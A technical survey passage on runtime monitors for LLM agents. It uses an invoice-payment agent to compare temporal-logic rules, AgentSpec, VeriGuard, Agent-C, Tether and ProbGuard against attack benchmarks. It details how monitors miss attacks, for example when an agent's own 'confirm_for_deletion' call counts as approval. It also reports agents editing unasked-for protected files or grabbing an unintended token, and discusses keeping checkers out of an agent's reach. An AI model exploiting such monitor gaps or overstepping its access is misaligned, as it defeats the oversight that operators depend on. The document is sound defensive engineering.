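Rules about elapsed time add a window to the operator. If change(s) means a change to supplier s's bank details, the three-day wait becomes:

□ ∀i,s,v ( pay(i,s,v) → ¬◆[0, 3 days] change(s) )

Metric temporal logic adds time windows to temporal logic. Kekatos and colleagues tested it on a rule that an agent may export data only with a consent no more than 24 hours old. The monitor MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after the consent, flagged one at 48 hours, and allowed a third export 10 hours after a new consent. The researchers had to write the test logs themselves because none of the attack recordings they studied includes timestamps.

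A window that counts events instead of hours can make an approval look older or more recent than it is. One payment call may make several facts true at once, such as a new ledger entry and a lower balance. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues warn that a monitor which receives these facts one by one will place them at different moments, so an approval will look too old. Ferrando notes that if a rule requires approval within the last six events and a filter removes routine diagnostics, an old approval can look recent.

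### What such rules caught

Kekatos and colleagues began with their five general approval rules, which cover deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating or configuring devices. The AgentDojo recordings of a GPT-4o agent contain 1,931 successful attacks and 123 harmless runs. The 483 chained attacks come from the STAC collection. R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them labelled unsafe. The table's detection rate is the share of successful attacks or unsafe records that the rules flagged, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs or safe records flagged.

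| Rule | Recordings | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | AgentDojo, all parts | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Five general rules | STAC | 71.8% | no harmless runs |
| Five general rules | R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |
| Approval before any payment | AgentDojo, banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payee known from account data | AgentDojo, banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Approval before sending data out | AgentDojo, office work | 42.5% | 15.2% |
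| Email recipient known from a directory | AgentDojo, office work | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The monitors evaluate the formulas reliably. On STAC, four monitors flagged exactly the same 347 chains, and one of them has a machine-checked proof of correctness. But the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so a list of forbidden keywords would have reached the same verdicts there. The researchers consider the five rules suitable for selecting runs for a person to review, but not for blocking actions.

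The payee rule does depend on history, and it cut the number of harmless banking runs flagged from 11 to 6, out of 25. That sample is small, but recordings of other models give firmer evidence, with 75 false alarms removed across 700 harmless banking runs. The payee rule cannot add false alarms, because it flags only payments that the general rule also flags.

Detection fell by about nine percentage points. The payee rule also flags every first payment to a new supplier, and it cannot stop an attacker who persuades the agent to overpay an existing one. The invoice agent's register and its approvals for exact amounts address these cases.

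The definitions of events mattered as much as the logic. The study's software classified each tool by looking for certain words in its name. The words for approvals at first included "ack", meant to match acknowledgements, but "ack" also appears in "slack". As a result, 595 calls to tools such as invite_user_to_slack counted as approvals and switched off the rules for the rest of each run. Fixing this raised the detection rate in the Slack part of AgentDojo from 40.3% to 63.9%.

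In one STAC attack, the agent calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The rules do not flag the deletion because the third tool's name contains "confirm", so they treat the agent's own call as approval. In the invoice agent's rules, approve must therefore refer to an entry in the manager's table, which the agent cannot change.

The low detection rate on R-Judge has a different cause. Most of its unsafe records involve leaked private information, false information or dangerous advice, which the order of tool calls does not reveal. Yet *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) reports rules that detected 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe. These rules also contain no language model, only tests such as "this argument matches this pattern". The difference is that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo derived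 them from R-Judge's own list of risks. Patterns can evidently catch much harmful text once someone has listed what to look for, but rules fitted to one benchmark may do worse on risks outside its list.

### What the trace has to record

AgentDojo's recordings lack approvals because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. In STAC, users reply during the run, but Kekatos and colleagues found words of approval before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains. They also examined τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything, and found the user's permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recordings. So the general rules are imprecise largely because of the attack recordings, and a company that makes its agent ask for approval could expect them to be more precise. Nobody can measure the improvement on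 τ-bench, because it contains no attacks.

A better checker cannot make up for missing records. Ferrando proves that an exact checker exists if and only if any two traces it cannot distinguish require the same verdict, since a checker always gives the same answer to the same input. If the log of approvals leaves out invoice numbers, an approval of invoice 8813 looks the same as an approval of invoice 8812. The checker must then allow both payments or refuse both, and one of those verdicts will be wrong.

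Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event. The right-hand column shows what they could contain when the agent pays invoice 8812.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 14 May, 10:32:07 |
| actor | invoice agent, second copy |
| tool | send_payment |
| action | pay |
| object | invoice 8812 |
| recipient | the paper supplier's bank account |
| source | the register entry that supplied the account number |
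| approval_id | the manager's entry in the approvals table |
| session_id | the agent's run that morning |
| state_before | $0 paid on this invoice |
| state_after | $4,200 paid on this invoice |
| trust_domain | company records, as opposed to incoming mail |

The attack recordings include the tool and the action, and in some runs the object and the recipient. None of them includes timestamps, the state before and after, or the trust domain. Adding a column is easy, but an approval_id column stays empty if the agent never has to wait for approval.

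Whoever writes a rule should also ask what happens when a fact is missing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) expresses its policies in Datalog, a database query language that treats anything it cannot derive from the recorded facts as false. This is safe for the rule "deny the call if there is no approval", since a lost approval only delays a payment. But it makes the rule "deny the email if it contains sensitive data" dangerous, because a document that nobody labelled is treated as harmless.

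### AgentSpec and VeriGuard

Few developers write temporal logic, and some tools offer them a simpler form. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule names a trigger, one or more conditions to check, and a response. The paper's example guards an agent that can transfer money:

- trigger: Transfer
- check: !is_to_family_member
- enforce: user_inspection

The exclamation mark means "not". Before each transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. It could instead stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. A rule takes effect only if all its conditions are true. Each condition is a small Python function that can examine the trace so far, so this rule depends on how `is_to_family_member` identifies family members. If that function compares first names, the system may treat a stranger called Bob as the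 user's son.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They report that the rules caught over 90% of risky programs from agents that write and run code. Their counts total 333 flagged programs, 58 of which human reviewers found harmless. With the rules in place, a household robot agent carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. A self-driving system with rules obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating the rules' conditions took less than three milliseconds on average. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the results are stronger evidence that the format can express such rules than that its users will anticipate new dangers.

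In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), the user describes a rule in English, and a language model writes the policy as a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with a separate list of constraints that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities and runs automatically generated tests. The program verifier Nagini then tries to prove {C_pre} p {C_post}, which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when function p starts, the conditions C_post hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the system returns the error to the model for another attempt.

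For the invoice agent, a condition in C_post might be "if the function allows the payment, the approved amount equals the requested amount". A test can confirm this for a few amounts, while a proof covers all of them.

On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent from 51.9% to zero. The agent completed 63.3% of its tasks, up from 42.1% without protection. A simpler guard, in which a language model judges each action directly, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof. The experiment supports writing the policy as code but gives no evidence that the proof stopped further attacks. On a second benchmark, which covers what each user may do on websites,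 the GPT-4o version of VeriGuard blocked 99% of forbidden actions, but about one in eleven of its refusals was wrong.

The proof shows only that the function satisfies the constraints, and a model wrote both from the same English request. If it misread the request, both may contain the same mistake and the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the constraints by hand. A language model also fills in the function's arguments at run time, so a correctly proved function can still receive the wrong amount.

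### When the formula misstates the policy

A checker can enforce a formula perfectly and still let the agent do what the policy was supposed to prevent. Palumbo and colleagues write that if a policy leaves out a condition, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent".

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that language models handled many requirements well but often reversed the "if ... then" in one of them. For the invoice agent, this mistake would turn "if paid, then approved" into "if approved, then paid", which permits payments without approval. In another requirement, only the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen, but the models often formalised only one of these two rules.

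*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) studied 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one case, GPT-4o translated "unless" as a plain "not", although in that sentence the word meant "until a condition occurs".

Vague requirements cause a different kind of error. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. Given "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule limiting speed in rain and fog applied only in the fast lane. The generated rules stopped 87.26% of risky code but prevented law-breaking in only five of the eight driving scenarios. o1 is now an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

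Experts make these mistakes too. Kekatos and colleagues print the payee rule as □ ∀p ( transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p) ), which puts "always" in front of the description of a violation. Read literally, the formula requires the agent to be sending money to every account at every moment, and never to a known one. Their results fit the intended rule, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

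A formula in the paper by Xiao and colleagues has a less visible error. The rule in English is that after an agent reads untrusted content, it needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. The printed formula only forbids sending before the first confirmation and does not include reading at all. Before that confirmation, it would block an agent that has read nothing untrusted. Afterward, it would allow every send, even if the agent had just opened a malicious email. A correct formula has to renew the ban on sending each time the agent reads untrusted content.

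Missing rules can matter more than faulty ones. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded violations of standard operating procedures, and their rules caught 75.1%. Correcting the most influential fact that the rules depend on raised this to only 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to requirements that no rule covered.

### Checking a translation

Checking a rule's form automatically is cheap. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies for coding agents into rules, all of which compiled within two attempts, for about three cents each. Compiling shows only that a rule is well formed, so the researchers also had two language-model agents cross-check every policy and people review 100 of them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) similarly checks form against a schema (a list of permitted types and fields) and uses a language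 model to judge the meaning.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant that turns policies into actions it must take, such as closing the windows when the air conditioning goes on. If the system cannot match an action to a real tool and its arguments, the rule becomes only advice to the model. This avoids invalid calls, but somebody should get a list of the rules the system no longer enforces.

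To see whether the rules match the policy's meaning, Palumbo and colleagues check whether every relevant requirement in the policy has at least one rule and whether every rule has a basis in the policy. They also use software to look for contradictory and redundant rules.

Translating the formula back into English lets someone who cannot read formulas compare it with the original rule. Xiao and colleagues do this for every formula before a person reviews it. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) automates a similar check for access permissions, and processing 1,148 rules took about three minutes. The method can fail if the model infers the rule's intent from a name in the formula, such as "reconfirm". The translation may then describe the rule its author meant to write rather than the one the formula states.

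A rule may need review even if it translates the policy faithfully. Xiao and colleagues turned three customer-service policies into rules and applied them to recorded runs of Claude 3.7. The agent did not complete any task four times out of four without breaking a rule, mostly because of one rule that forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed all four times without a violation rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. Before enforcing such a rule, the builder should ask the policy's owner whether it matters.

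The most direct check is to run the rule on short traces with known answers. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends tests that exercise every rule, scenarios from people who did not write the rules, and mutation tests. In a mutation test, the developer deliberately introduces a mistake into a rule, such as a deleted condition, and sees whether any test fails. If none fails, the tests would also have missed that mistake in the original rule.

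For the invoice agent's first invariant, six traces cover the errors that seem most likely:

| Trace | Correct verdict | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 8812 for $4,200, pay $4,200 | allow | a rule that blocks everything |
| Pay 8812, then approve it | violation | ignoring the order of events |
| Approve 8812, withdraw the approval, pay | violation | "once" instead of "since" |
| Approve 8812 for $4,200, pay $4,300 | violation | leaving out the amount |
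| Approve 8813, pay 8812 | violation | leaving out the invoice number |
| Approve 8812, never pay | allow | a reversed "if ... then" |

The manager who approves the invoices can write this table without knowing formal logic. The manager should do so before seeing the formula, because people who have read it tend to test only the cases it covers.

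## Where and when to run the check

A correct rule can still fail if the checker applies it at the wrong moment. Suppose the checker confirms at 10:32 that the manager has approved invoice 8812, the manager withdraws the approval at 10:33, and the agent sends the money at 10:34. The checker's verdict was right at 10:32, but the company has paid an invoice without a valid approval.

A check can run at five points. Later checks generally have better information about what the action does but are less able to prevent it.

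| When the check runs | What the checker can observe | What it can still prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of time, as a forecast | The current state and records of earlier runs | The steps that lead to a violation | Alarms about violations that would never have happened |
| While the model writes a call | The trace and the call so far | The call | Time spent generating new calls |
| Just before execution | The trace and the finished call | The call | A short delay |
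| On staged effects | What the action did in a temporary copy | Permanent effects | Slower execution, and effects that have to wait |
| After execution | The resulting state | Later actions, and sometimes lasting damage | Harm that has already happened |

### While the model writes the call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is generating it. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks the type of each argument as it appears. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules mention and adds the call to the trace. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to check whether the run can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, Agent-C deletes the call and has the model write another.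 After a fixed number of failures, the agent gets an error message and no tool runs.

For example, a customer-service agent has to identify a customer before opening an order. When someone asks to return a camera, the model may begin with a call to open the order. Agent-C deletes that call before the order system receives it, and the model looks up the customer first.

Agent-C can also track actions the agent still has to take. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent can still close it later. If the model tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but it cannot make the model close the file.

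On the retail tasks of τ-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93.0% of runs without protection and in all runs with Agent-C. On the airline tasks, the figure rose from 70.0% to 100%. The perfect scores largely follow from the design, since the agent cannot make a call that breaks the encoded rules. The more informative result is that the agent did not become less useful. It completed 80.5% of retail tasks within the policy, up from 76.5%, and 43.5% of airline tasks, up from 42.0%.

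Agent-C's extra work raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds with the open model Qwen3-32B. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities that Agent-C needs to delete and rewrite part of an answer, so with their models it must request a whole new answer. Kamath and colleagues compared both methods on retail tasks with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Neither let a violation through, but the agent completed 42.1% of tasks when Agent-C could rewrite part of an answer and 36.5% when it had to start again.

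### Just before execution

A check on the finished call works with any model because it needs no access to the generation process. It can also be fast, as in AgentSpec, where a rule's conditions take less than three milliseconds to evaluate.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote the τ-bench policies as AgentSpec rules and rejected every call that broke one. With Qwen3-32B, the agent followed the policy in 84.1% of retail runs and 79.3% of airline runs. AgentSpec failed to enforce the limits on flight cancellations, and Kamath and colleagues note that such systems cannot express conditions on the data behind the tools. Agent-C can, for instance, look up whether a refund goes to the original payment method. The later timing of AgentSpec's check does not explain the remaining violations, since a check at either moment can stop the same call. Agent-C completed more retail tasks (53.3% against 37.4%)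 but slightly fewer airline tasks (35.8% against 38.7%).

Checking a call in advance works best when its effects are clear from the call itself, as with a payment that includes the amount and recipient. If a command starts a script, the command may show almost nothing about what the script will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) tested Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands before they run. On recorded runs, it caught 91.6% of attacks and flagged 9.7% of harmless runs. Given the researchers' written policy, it flagged only 3.5% of harmless runs but caught fewer attacks, 89.2%. Neither version caught attacks inside scripts whose behaviour was not visible from the command line.

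### Letting a command run before accepting its effects

Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, finds out what a command does by running it in isolation:

1. Tether starts the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. The command can read the real files, but everything it writes goes into the layer.
2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system such as "open this file" or "connect to this address". A local proxy holds outgoing network requests.
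3. Tether translates the system calls into eleven kinds of action, including read, copy, delete and upload. It cannot follow data exactly inside an arbitrary program, so it errs on the side of caution. If a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether assumes that B contains data from A.
4. The policy engine checks each action against the rules and the labels on the files involved.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards the layer.

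In the paper's example, an agent may read a confidential inventory file and may upload a harmless status report to an outside website, but the inventory must not leave the company.

| Command | Label on the report before | Verdict | Label on the report after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | public | allow | public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | public | allow | sensitive |
| Upload the report | sensitive | deny | sensitive |

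The first and third commands are identical, so a checker that looks only at the command would have to treat them alike. Tether allows one and denies the other because the copy changed the report's label. The label would also follow the data through a chain of intermediate files. Uploads of unrelated public files would still go through.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding and system administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks and raised false alarms in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, so a company might want to know about them anyway. Another 17 came from broad searches that opened confidential files, whether or not the agent used their contents. The remaining seven involved websites not declared for the task.

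The researchers refined their policy by repeatedly running it on benchmark traces, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Also, "in scope" covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects Tether can model. It leaves out background processes and database operations, as well as attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as a harmful change to code the agent is allowed to edit. Among the excluded runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% in one collection and 22.1% in the other required someone to understand the content. A stricter policy that bans background processes and database access could intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5%, but it would also stop legitimate work that uses them.

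Tracing significantly slowed the experiments, though the paper doesn't quantify the slowdown. The prototype can read encrypted web traffic only for the services simulated in the tests.

Staging also works only for effects that can be delayed. Tether decides whether to allow a network request while the command is still running, and discarding the file layer cannot undo a request that the proxy has already forwarded. Nor can it recall a payment that the invoice agent has sent. The company could stage payments by having the agent add them to a batch that the bank releases at 5 p.m., with the checker examining the whole batch just before then. Emails could wait in a similar queue. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions a system called Cordon that holds outgoing effects in an "out-box" while it validates them.

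### When the facts change after the check

Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data while it works, but a company that runs several copies of an agent cannot rely on that.

Suppose the company lowers its daily cap from $50,000 to $20,000 over a holiday, and the agents have already spent $12,000 that day. Two copies now try to pay $6,000 each.

| Step | First copy | Second copy | Total spent |
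|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total: $12,000 | | $12,000 |
| 2 | | Reads the total: $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 3 | $18,000 is under the cap: allow | | $12,000 |
| 4 | | $18,000 is under the cap: allow | $12,000 |
| 5 | Pays $6,000 | | $18,000 |
| 6 | | Pays $6,000 | $24,000 |

Each payment passes the check on its own, but together they exceed the cap by $4,000. Checking closer to the moment of payment makes this less likely but does not prevent it.

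Reserving the money before paying solves this. The database checks and updates the day's total in one indivisible step, adding $6,000 only if the result is at most $20,000. The first copy's reservation raises the total to $18,000. The second would raise it to $24,000, so the database refuses it. The company releases the first reservation if the bank rejects the payment, but keeps it if the outcome is unknown.

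Database researchers call this method escrow. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* notes that a single transaction can include both the check and its effect when they are in the same transactional system. A bank transfer happens outside the company's database, so the reservation has to come first.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* measures what happens when data change between check and action. Its agents perform sixteen kinds of database operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. Just before each write, the experiment changes the data, either in a way that makes the operation unsafe or in a way that does not matter. With no check, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. Checking in the application and then writing separately gave the same figure, because the experiment made each change between the check and the write.

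Three guards that ran as part of the write itself allowed no unsafe writes under the conditions they were built for. They differed in how much harmless work they blocked:

| Guard | Refuses the write if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Operations completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | the record the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
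| Condition | the safety conditions no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

If the manager adds a comment to the approval of invoice 8812 just before the payment, the version guard blocks the payment. The condition guard allows it because the approval still covers the same supplier and amount. The condition guard took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to avoid it.

The version guard also needs a reliable version number. When the guard used the number the language model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they were shown. One small model, Phi-4-mini, did so in 43.7% of its requests. When the software recorded the number itself, there were no unsafe writes.

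The condition guard protects only against hazards its conditions cover. The study tested five that they did not cover, including a quota that ran out and an approval that expired, and the guard blocked none of them. Adding the missing condition may not be enough if it concerns another table. In one test, the guard was set to block the deletion of a file if another table contained a reference to it. This worked when the reference was already there, but failed in all 100 trials where another process was adding the reference at the same moment. It worked in every trial once both processes had to acquire the same lock first. For the invoice agent, the program that withdraws approvals and the program that starts payments should likewise have to acquire the same lock first.

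These experiments forced changes into the gap, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. With random timing, a separate check just before the write let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. A company that makes a thousand payments a month might accept that rate for spelling mistakes in the reference field, but not for duplicate payments.

### Actions that a checker can only observe

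Some violations begin outside the agent, as when a manager withdraws an approval, a supplier changes banks, or a deadline passes. Basin and colleagues distinguish actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as an administrator changing someone's permissions. Most checkers cannot stop the administrator, but they can take the new permissions into account when deciding what to allow next.

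Under their definition, a checker can enforce a property only if every violation becomes final at an action the checker can prevent. The invoice agent's first invariant meets this condition because it refers to approval at the time of the request, so only a payment request can break it.

Where a checker runs determines whether it can prevent an action. A checker in front of the payment tool can refuse a transfer that a checker reading the bank statement the next morning could only observe. Before deciding where to run the check, the builder should list the actions that could break each property and find the last point at which the company can still stop each one.

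### Predicting a violation

Where the checker cannot prevent the final step, an early warning may still give someone time to act. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the probability that a run will stay safe. Their system describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". From recorded runs it learns how often each combination of facts leads to each other one. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of staying safe from state s is then

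P(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × P(s′),

where the sum covers every possible next state s′. P is 0 for an unsafe state and 1 for a run that has ended safely.

In a made-up example, a household robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. In 80% of runs it switches the stove off and finishes safely. In the other 20% it leaves the room, and half of those times it fails to return before the safety limit. The probability of staying safe is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 in the kitchen and 0.5 once the robot has left. If the system intervenes when this probability falls below 0.8, it acts as soon as the robot leaves, well before the limit.

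Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on a simulated self-driving car and a simulated household robot. With a threshold of 0.3, the system warned of all seven violations in the driving tests and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations, so some were too late to be useful. Raising the threshold to 0.5 made some warnings come earlier, but the false alarm rate rose to 75%, and to 100% at 0.7.

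Each driving check took about 100 milliseconds. Household checks took less than 50 milliseconds with probabilities calculated in advance. Collecting runs to learn from is a larger burden. The experiments used 30 runs for each scenario. A formal guarantee for the household robot, with an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, would have required at least 530.

Neither test involved a software agent, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the method would predict a bad payment. It seems best suited to problems that a company has often seen before. For example, using data from past months, it could estimate by noon whether the approved invoices still waiting will push the day's payments over the cap. It would be much less useful against fraud, because most companies have few recorded frauds to learn from.

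### Checking the result afterwards

Many benchmarks for agents check only the result. τ-bench compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one a correct run would have produced. AppWorld, in which agents use simulated everyday apps, runs tests on the final databases and also looks for changes the task did not call for. Both let an agent reach the goal by any route because they don't compare its actions with a fixed list.

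The final state does not show everything an agent did. If an agent reads someone's order details to a stranger, the database stays the same. Kamath and colleagues therefore also examined the trace and counted a task as successful only if the agent both completed it and followed the policy. The final state also may not show who did the work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* counts an operation as safely completed if the final result is valid, even if another process produced it.

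A check run after an action can still find what an earlier check missed. In the same study, a separate program compared the event log and the final state with its own table of requirements. It flagged all five dangers that the condition guard had let through. The program could read tables that the guard did not, but by then the unsafe write had already happened.

A deployed checker rarely has as much access as a benchmark's checker. The benchmark's designers own every database in the simulated world, know the correct answer, and can keep everyone else from changing anything during the run. The invoice agent's company can read its own ledger, but it may not receive the bank's record until the next morning, and it never sees the supplier's books. It also has no correct version of today's ledger to compare against, and because staff add invoices and correct records while the agent works, a difference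 between yesterday's state and today's does not show that the agent did something wrong.

Invariants help here because the company can check them without knowing the correct answer in advance. Each night, it can match every payment on the bank statement with one approval and one ledger entry. This would catch a payment that bypassed the checker, for example through a forgotten login. If the match runs before the next batch of payments goes out, it can also prevent a repeat of the mistake.

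### Responding to a violation

Blocking is the right default for actions that nobody can reverse, which include most of the invoice agent's payments. A blocked agent often tries again, however, and the wording of the refusal makes a large difference. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* gave four small open models different messages after a block in situations where no retry was safe:

| Message to the agent | Unsafe retries |
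|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A safety condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| This particular condition failed, with the value found | 1.6% |

A message such as "payment refused: the manager withdrew approval of invoice 8812 at 10:33" is better than "payment failed", but the checker still has to test the next attempt.

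Asking the agent to revise an action usually lets it complete more of its work than stopping the run does. Without protection, the household robot in the ProbGuard tests behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Halting it whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the robot then completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When the system instead warned the model and let it choose again, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 47.7% of its tasks. Revision is a reasonable choice for a badly worded email. For a payment, a warning that the agent may ignore is too weak, so the checker should block the action and explain why.

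Undoing an action may not fix the error that led to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A language model judged the runs using a written protocol, and the researchers did not rerun the agents to test its judgements. It judged that restoring the agents' own state to the point before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, it found the fault in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated the error. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the error.

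Restoring an agent can also cause harm. If the company returns the invoice agent to its state at 10:30, the agent loses its record of the payment it made at 10:34 and may send it again. Ordinary software guards against this by attaching the same identifier to every attempt at a request, but a language model writes the request anew each time, so an identifier based on its wording may not match. The company should keep the payment log outside the state it restores, and identify repeated invoices by supplier and invoice number.

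Escalation makes sense when a person has information the checker lacks. The manager knows whether an approval is still valid, and a phone call to the supplier can confirm a new bank account. Escalating every stopped action would soon overwhelm the people reviewing them. Real attacks are rare, so most stopped actions will be harmless even if the false alarm rate is low. If waiting will resolve the problem, as with the three-day delay after a change of bank details, the checker can hold the payment and try again without asking anyone.

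### When the checker fails

A checker can crash, time out or lose its connection to the approvals table. The designer must decide in advance whether the action goes ahead when this happens. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver confirms that it is compatible with the rules, so it rejects the call if the solver times out. The Tether evaluation instead counted runs as allowed when tracing timed out. This barely affected the results, because only one attack run timed out and Tether had already blocked it. In a live system, the same choice would let a slow command through unchecked.

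The invoice agent should hold payments when the checker is down. Most invoices allow 30 days, so a delay of a few hours does little harm, and the agent can keep reading invoices and preparing drafts. If the fault lasts into the next day, the finance director can release urgent payments by hand.

It must also be clear when a component has failed. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 recorded runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request, which crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A payment system could fail similarly if it treated an empty reply from the checker as "no violations found". The checker should return an explicit "allow" for each payment it approves, and the payment tool should refuse any payment without one.

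Checks that run after the fact can fail without anyone noticing, since a nightly comparison that never started produces no alarms. The comparison should send a report every morning, even when it finds nothing, and someone at the company should investigate if the report does not arrive.

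## Keeping the checker and its evidence out of the agent's reach

A checker's verdicts mean little if the agent can edit the checker's rules, bypass it or write the records it reads. An agent may do these things without hostile intent. The PocketOS agent, for example, was trying to fix a credential mismatch when it picked up a token that nobody had meant it to use.

Designers of shared computers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out how to protect such a machine against a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run any program. Most of the analysis still holds if the user is an AI agent.

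### Anderson's three requirements

The design centres on a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs every time.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the designers exempt some programs from a check that must run every time, those programs become part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The mechanism must be small because the system's security depends on it alone, and nobody can establish that a huge program works correctly in every case.

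Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not run every time. If the operating system itself is considered the checker, then the checker and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Testers had already broken into the system several times.

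Anderson thought a developer could build a secure query system even on such a machine, provided that users had only the query facilities and could not write programs. The main remaining risk was a trap door left by someone who built or maintained the software. An agent that can call only a few fixed tools is in much the same position as a user of such a system. An agent with a shell can write and run programs, so it is much harder to confine. The invoice agent does not need a shell, so it should not have one.

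### A separate payment service

Anderson describes permissions with a matrix that has a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. For the invoice agent's company, it could look like this:

| | Bank credential | Checker's rules | Approvals | Supplier register | Payment log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | none | read | read | read | read |
| Payment service | use | read | read | read | add entries |
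| Manager | none | read | read and write | read | read |
| Accounts clerk | none | read | read | read and write | read |
| Two administrators together | replace | change | none | none | read |

The payment service is a new program that runs on its own machine under its own account and holds the only credential that can move money. The agent's payment tool now sends each request to this service instead of contacting the bank. The service tests the first four invariants, reserves the amount against the daily cap and then instructs the bank. The agent cannot log in to that machine, so it cannot stop the service or change its code.

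A checker that runs as a plug-in inside the agent's own program is much weaker if the agent can also run commands or edit files, because the agent can then change the plug-in and its rule file. Many developers would still find this setup easier.

The rules need the same protection. In the matrix, the agent can read them, which helps it plan, but only two administrators acting together can change them. The service records which version of the rules it used for each payment. A rule that exists only in the agent's instructions is not part of the checker, because the agent can ignore it.

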